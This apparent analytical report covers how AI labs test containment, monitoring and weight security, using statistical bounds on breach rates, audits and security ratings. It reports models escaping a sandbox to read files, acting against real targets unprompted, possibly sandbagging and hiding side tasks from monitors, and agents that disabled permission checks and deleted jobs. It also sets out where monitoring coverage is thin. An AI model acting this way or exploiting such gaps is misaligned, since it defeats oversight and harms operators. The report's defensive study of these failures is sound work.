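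A failed theft is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The team has weeks instead of years, and it can't threaten employees or place a spy in the company long before the exercise. Failure is therefore some evidence that the defenses would stop criminals with similar skills, but very little evidence that they would stop the state attacker that the SL5 draft assumes.

Testers can attack the monitoring too. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI use. According to ai.rud.is, the employee found several new ones, and Anthropic had fixed only some of them by August.

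### Letting AI agents attack

AI agents can repeat an attack far more often than people can, including after every software update. They also find routes that nobody listed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that an outside partner testing Claude Mythos 5.1 saw the model use a flaw in its sandbox to read files beyond the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but a claim that the model could not read those files would have been false.

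The most important result for outbound containment came in December 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. It reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. AISI had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

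Some of the conditions favoured the models. Nobody defended the network during the runs, and an alert security team might have noticed the models and cut them off. A set-up error also gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards too, but a thief with stolen weights could do the same.

Because attempts cost so little, even a low success rate is a serious problem. At $168 per attempt, $10,000 pays for about 60 attempts. If defenders stopped 95% of attempts and each was independent, the chance of at least one success would still be about 95%. This figure is pessimistic if defenders notice the early attempts, because they would learn from them.

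A company should therefore not count its internal network as a barrier against an agent with strong hacking skills. If such an agent escapes its sandbox, the blast-radius estimate should include every system on that network. Weights, signing keys and logs need separate boundaries that still work when an attacker controls the rest of the network, and someone has to watch them at all hours.

When an agent fails to break out, the result applies only to that model with those tools and that budget. The model may also have deliberately underperformed. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

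Testing a model's behaviour cannot replace testing the containment boundary. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as that seen in its 2026 incidents. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution and runs in a deliberately misconfigured environment. If a model stops during that exercise, it has behaved well once, but the operator still doesn't know whether the sandbox would have held if the model had continued.

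### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose an agent completes 300 test runs without a breach. If the chance of a breach in each run is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01, or 1%

If a containment test finds no breaches, three divided by the number of runs gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the breach rate. After 300 runs without a breach, the real rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate just under 1%. If the company runs the agent 100,000 times a month, that rate would mean about 1,000 monthly breaches.

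| Clean test runs | 95% upper bound per run | Breaches a month at that rate, in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The company would need 300,000 runs without a breach, or three months of normal use, to bring the bound down to one breach a month. Exercises with human testers are far too few to provide this kind of evidence. Even if five staged thefts were independent and all failed, the upper bound on a thief's chance of success would still be 45%.

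Small tests can easily miss a common problem. In July 2026 AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models that had internet access, and in ten of the runs (8%) a model acted against real targets on its own. If every run had the same 8% chance of this, a test of ten runs would have a 43% chance of finding nothing. The 8% is an average over different models, whose rates may differ widely. According to ai.rud.is, Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions against real targets and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

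The bound doesn't hold if the runs share information. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 groups of ten, and agents in the same group can read each other's files. The company then has 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 9.5% per group. Normal use may connect many more agents than the test did, so one agent's discovery could help thousands of others, much as a leftover key helped OpenAI's agents in July.

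Better models also make the bound useless. However many times GPT-5.6 Sol failed on AISI's network, no one could have predicted from those failures that its successors would succeed every time. The count should go back to zero when the model, its tools, its computing budget or the boundary changes. The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the test, so a test on ordinary work doesn't cover tasks that an attacker writes to make the agent break out.

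A company can mislead itself by repeating a test until it passes. An agent with a 1% chance of breaching containment on each run has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a breach. If the company repeats the 300-run test ten times without fixing the cause, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 40%. The company should therefore record every run and fix the cause of any breach before starting a new count.

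### Breaches that nobody sees

The calculation also assumes that the company notices every breach. If its monitors catch one in five, 300 runs without an alert give an upper bound of 5% on the breach rate, or up to 5,000 breaches a month in the same example.

Anthropic's monitoring coverage varies widely. Its monitors check all the written reasoning from common agent software, 25% of the high-impact tool calls from common coding agents and 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models use tools. ai.rud.is reports that the incidents behind Anthropic's higher rating for misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, if calls are sampled independently, the chance of checking at least one harmful call is 18% when there are 100 of them and 86% when there are 1,000. The monitor must also recognise the call as harmful. A company can measure this by adding known harmful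 transcripts to the traffic and counting how many its monitors flag.

In one case, the first sign of a containment failure was the damage it caused. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

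thezvi doubts Anthropic's argument that it would notice a misbehaving model, given how long it overlooked the internet access in its own tests. Even a thorough search needs a clear denominator. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in 47,000, which sounds rare. But if only a small share of those runs had internet access, the rate among runs that could have caused such an incident was much higher. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asked Anthropic which models, period and types of test the figure covered, and whether the company could now affirm that there were no other incidents.

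### What an outside auditor can add

An outside auditor can repeat the company's tests, read its records and interview its staff, and may find problems that employees have stopped noticing or would rather not report. Outsiders can also find incidents on their own. Researchers said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten websites that the company had not disclosed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

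What an audit can establish depends on what the auditor can see. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of risks from automated research, it saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages left out of the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* tries to identify the conclusions that depend on this private evidence. The review didn't cover weight security, but an audit of weight security could use the same arrangement.

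The public has much less information. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten controls on its weights, including hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts. It removed its caveats about six of them from the public version without identifying the six. This is reasonable, since a list of exceptions would help a thief, but readers can't tell whether an exception affects a minor system or the main weight store. An auditor could review the exceptions without publishing them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern Anthropic, may request an outside review of the report but had not done so, according to thezvi.

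Some outside evaluators base their grades entirely on published documents, as Stelling and colleagues did when they graded twelve companies' safety frameworks in 2025. A high grade would mean that a company had made good plans, but an auditor would still have to check whether it had carried them out. A low grade doesn't prove that protection is missing, because a company may do more than it publishes.

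### Ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders but not the stronger state attackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *Closing the AI Security Gap* (attacksurfaceai) had earlier put the leading AI companies at roughly SL3.

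Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a serious limitation because reviewers without that access can't count the copies of the weights or test whether two-party approval works, so they could miss both strong defences and serious gaps. The difference between ratings of "at" and "just below" SL3 therefore means little.

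The broader finding is better supported, because Anthropic has said much the same about itself. In its August risk report, Anthropic still treats sophisticated insiders and state attackers who combine new zero-days as outside the scope of its ASL-3 protections. That fits a rating just below SL3. Anthropic also says that no leading developer can yet stop such attackers, though it is investing heavily in doing so.

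Anthropic has made few changes to the scope of these protections since May 2025, while its models have become much more valuable to steal. The company expects preventing theft to get harder because it keeps adding computing sites run by providers whose security varies, and because stricter customer checks make theft more attractive to anyone who can no longer get what they want through an account.

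One rating for a whole company can also hide a weak point. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) reports that the level describes the companies, not their individual models. A customer or regulator should ask for a separate rating for each model that covers every place holding a copy of it, and for the date of the review.

Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen says better protection would require isolated systems, stricter control of suppliers and less access for employees, though these measures could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, still thinks the companies should have to do much more. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments with them, which would help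 a company decide what kinds of attackers to imitate in its tests.
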